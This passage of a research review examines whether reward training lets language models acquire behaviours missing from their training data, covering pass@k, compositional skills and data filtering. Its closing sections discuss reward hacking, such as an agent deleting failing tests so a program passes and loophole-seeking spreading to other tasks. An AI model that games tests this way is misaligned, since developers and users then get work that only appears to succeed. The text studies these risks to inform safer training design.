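*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reports mixed results with GPT-4o. The researchers trained the model on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any demonstrations of their behavior. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a few replies typical of one chatbot, presented as the model's own, and asked for its name. After the German replies, it could identify itself as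 Pangolin, but after the vowel replies, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than before.

Their second experiment matters more for coverage. They trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A version first trained on the descriptions learned the behavior more fully than one that was not. So data that only describe a behavior can make it easier to train that behavior later.

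GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. All the models in these tests are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. But in most of these experiments, the researchers built the training set around the facts to be combined. Ordinary pretraining text contains far more irrelevant material, which could make inference harder, though its variety could also help. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. In the closest experiment to a safety test, Li, Tang and colleagues trained a small model only on acceptable statements about an invented medical world, and it could still name drugs that would cause a given harm.

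### Measuring what a model can already do

Reinforcement learning is another way to get past a gap in the data. For mathematics and programming, developers usually have the model write several answers to a problem and check them with a program. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. If all the answers fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the original model, called the base model, ever succeeds.

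Researchers estimate this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001, this is 0.1% with one sample, 12% with 128 and 64% with 1,024.

Pass@k is a rough measure of coverage. Suppose a new policy always solves the problem by giving only the base model's successful answers, in their original proportions. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the new policy gives each of these answers 1/p times as often, so its concentrability coefficient is 1/p, or 1,000 in this example. A KL penalty would do little to prevent this change, because the new policy's KL divergence from the base model is only 6.9 nats.

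The measure can err in both directions. If a model fails all 1,024 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 tries.

### The case that reward training only sharpens

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. They found that reward-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the advantage often disappeared with many attempts because the base model found many of the same solutions (recounted in Qu, *Primitives and Paths*, 2026).

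*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reward training and right afterward. When sampled repeatedly, the original model solved 60% of the problems within four tries and all 29 within 64.

In a related model, the researchers found that much of the early improvement came from learning to format answers as the grader expected. They produced about the same improvement without reward training by strengthening a few features of the base model's internal activity. This raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reward training. But longer reward training also improved the mathematics. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

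Reward training can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 than the base model's.

If reward training could only make a model's existing behaviors more likely, it would be easier to design for. A developer could sample the base model many times and, if the dangerous behavior never appeared, expect reward training not to produce it.

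### From no successes to complete success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted a task that a model could not have practiced, so they turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into an invented programming language. Each robot carries a strip of colored tape, and the program has to accept or reject the robot based on its tape, for example on whether the tape contains a certain sequence of colors. The program can only remove colors from the front of the tape and add them to the end. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 0% at pass@128, meaning that it solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After reward training, it scored 100%.

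Rewarding only perfect programs didn't work at first, because the model never wrote one. The researchers therefore began with partial credit for each test a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, but by then the model occasionally wrote a perfect program, though far less than 1% of the time. They then rewarded only perfect programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly.

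This method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a perfect program even with partial credit. In another experiment, practice on related puzzles worked in place of partial credit, but only if those puzzles required a similar kind of solution. Equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers didn't prepare the model for puzzles about finding patterns.

The same researchers also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. Afterward, the model could combine what it had learned, solving 60% to 70% of problems with two of these complications, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a perfectly repeating path.

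### Watching a model build shortcuts

A model that has read much of the internet may have seen something similar to any puzzle. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters. In this language, each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. Suppose the rules include

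- b expands to dff
- c expands to ae
- a expands to bc

The word "bae" then contracts to "bc", which contracts to "a". In pretraining, the model saw random chains of such steps, one rule at a time. In reward training, it had to contract a long word to a single letter within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

The researchers made some words too long to contract one rule at a time within this limit. They gave the base model 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. It solved ten problems at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reward training on only the three easiest levels, the model could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts.

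The model did so by inventing shortcuts that were absent from pretraining, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step or applying two separate rules at once. These shortcuts became common only after the model had got better at the single steps, and it then reused them on new problems.

The model could also have cheated, because the reward didn't depend on whether the intermediate steps were valid. A simpler method, training the model to imitate only its successful attempts, led to many invalid steps. Reward training led to fewer because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 6 of the 12 failures. Imitation trains the model to repeat the step along with the rest of the successful attempt. Reward training makes the step less likely, because it appears in 25% of successes and 50% of failures.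 This helps only if the step usually leads to failure. If an invalid step reliably earned the reward, the same comparison would make it more common.

Shortcuts also emerged sooner when contractions tended to follow one another in the base model's pretraining data. Breaking up these runs while keeping the number of contractions about the same led to far fewer shortcuts. So the order of a behavior's parts in a dataset affects how easily a model can later combine them, even if each part appears just as often.

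To check the result in an ordinary language model, Abdulsalam and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. Before reward training, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even in 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it solved 27 of 40 of these longer problems at the easiest level and 4 of 40 at the hardest, with 16 attempts per problem. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had neither shown nor required.

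### At the edge of competence

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

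On problems of the length used in pretraining, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue's result. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems beyond the pretraining range. Training on much harder problems did not produce the same gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward training adds skills only at the edge of a model's competence. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding tests well, so they are mostly within the model's competence, while invented puzzles can be just beyond it.

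Another of their experiments tested how little pretraining in a setting is enough. The base model practiced problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only the simplest problems in a second, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reward training failed to carry the longer solutions over to it. At 1%, reward training succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

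This threshold is hard to apply to a real filter because Zhang's experiment doesn't show whether the share of the data or the absolute amount matters. If a subject made up 1% of the 500 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' main training text, it would still make up about 0.02% after filtering, given the miss rate of their keyword list. That is about 100 million tokens, as many as 1% of the 10 billion in Zhang's experiment.

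### Why partial credit makes such a difference

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the difficulty of learning an answer depends on the base model. Suppose the answer has N tokens, with k possible choices for each, and only one answer is correct. The number of times a learner has to check an answer then grows in proportion to

- 1/α, if the base model gives the correct answer with probability α and the reward depends only on the complete answer
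- kᴺ in the worst case, if the base model does no better than guessing
- N × k at most, if the reward checks each token as the model writes it

For example, the delivery robot at a locked gate may need a million attempts to guess a six-digit code it knows nothing about. If it has read something that narrows the code to 500 possibilities, several hundred attempts are usually enough. If the keypad lights up after every correct digit, the robot needs at most 60 tries, ten for each digit.

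These are worst cases for a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer. In that setting, rewarding only complete answers can require exponentially more training, whatever the algorithm. The result helps to explain the Manufactoria experiment, where partial credit also gave the model information before it had a complete solution. Easier problems can also provide this early information. More than half of the reward training in the letter language used words that the base model had room to contract one step at a time, and what it learned from them also helped with longer words.

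### When the parts are not enough

A model can have all the parts of a skill and still fail to combine them. Qu taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. In reward training, the models then had to apply sequences of two to four operations that included both. The table shows the share of sampled answers that were correct before and after reward training.

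| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| One, plus 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

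All three models could do both operations almost perfectly after learning them separately, but only Gemma learned to combine them without seeing combined examples. According to its training logs, this was because Gemma could already solve a few of the training problems before reward training began. It had solved six of the 2,000 at least once in 64 samples per problem. The other models learned to combine the operations only after seeing combined examples, and 100 were enough.

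Gemma's result suggests that testing a base model by sampling can miss a rare ability. Gemma had failed all 9,600 attempts on 150 separate test problems. Suppose it solved each of the six training problems just once, a success rate of about one in 21,000. At that rate, a test with 9,600 attempts would miss the ability about 64% of the time.

Testing for each skill separately can also fail. The models in the last row had learned the second operation only from combined examples. They could use it correctly within a longer solution but almost always failed when Qu asked for it alone. A developer who tested only for the separate skill would have concluded that the models lacked it.

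### How rewarded strategies spread

Reward training can also strengthen a strategy on tasks outside the training. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from a model before reward training with 16 from after it. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still have been capable of these strategies, since one that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

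Their explanation is that the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that similar tasks share their preferences among strategies. In the simplest case, with two strategies and one training task, the theory gives

new odds on another task = old odds × (change in odds on the training task)ᶜ

where c measures how similarly the model represents the two tasks. Suppose a strategy has odds of 1 to 999 on some task, and training on a different task multiplies its odds there by 10,000. With c = 0.5, its odds on the first task rise 100-fold, to about 9%. The chance of seeing it at least once in 16 answers goes from 1.6% to 78%, although nobody trained the model on that task.

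Training can raise or lower pass@k without adding any new strategy. Training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1024 on a puzzle called BoxNet from 34% to 51%. When training favored the wrong strategies, the model used the right ones less often and its coverage shrank.

This matters for safety because rewarding one behavior may make an omitted behavior more likely. If an agent learns on harmless programming tasks that looking for loopholes in the tests earns reward, it may become more likely to look for them elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues didn't test harmful strategies, and their theory treats the model's representation of each task as fixed, so their work gives a reason to test for this effect but doesn't measure it.

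### Removing the parts instead of the whole

Omitting a behavior from the demonstrations does little to prevent it if its parts remain and a reward favors combining them. Suppose a software agent's demonstrations never show anyone deleting a failing test to make a program pass, but do show people opening files, deleting lines and running tests. If the agent's reward is the share of tests that pass, deleting the failing test will earn more than a failed repair, and the agent needs to try it only occasionally for training to make it common.

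Removing a part that the behavior requires is safer. In Qu's experiment, models that had never seen the second operation learned nothing from reward training. Removal works for specialized parts, such as a rare laboratory technique, but a designer can't remove line deletion from programming data. If every part of a behavior is ordinary, the designer has to control the reward instead, and avoid giving credit for partial progress or for easier versions of the behavior.

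How easily a program can check success also matters. A program can test immediately whether an attack on a computer succeeded, so a developer or an attacker could run thousands of attempts. Testing a biological method requires a laboratory and takes days or weeks, which makes this kind of training much harder. General practice in programming may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement in hacking after Moonshot's cuts, although Moonshot's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that practice.

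Robots that learn offline can also combine parts of different recordings, and pessimism doesn't penalize new sequences of familiar states and actions. Suppose some recordings show a warehouse robot taking bleach to a storeroom and others show it taking ammonia there, but none shows it delivering both, which could produce toxic gas if they spilled. If the state includes what is already in the room, the second delivery is outside the data and a pessimistic robot avoids it. If the state includes only the robot's position and load, every step is in the data, and a reward for filling the nearest storeroom can lead the robot to store the two chemicals together.
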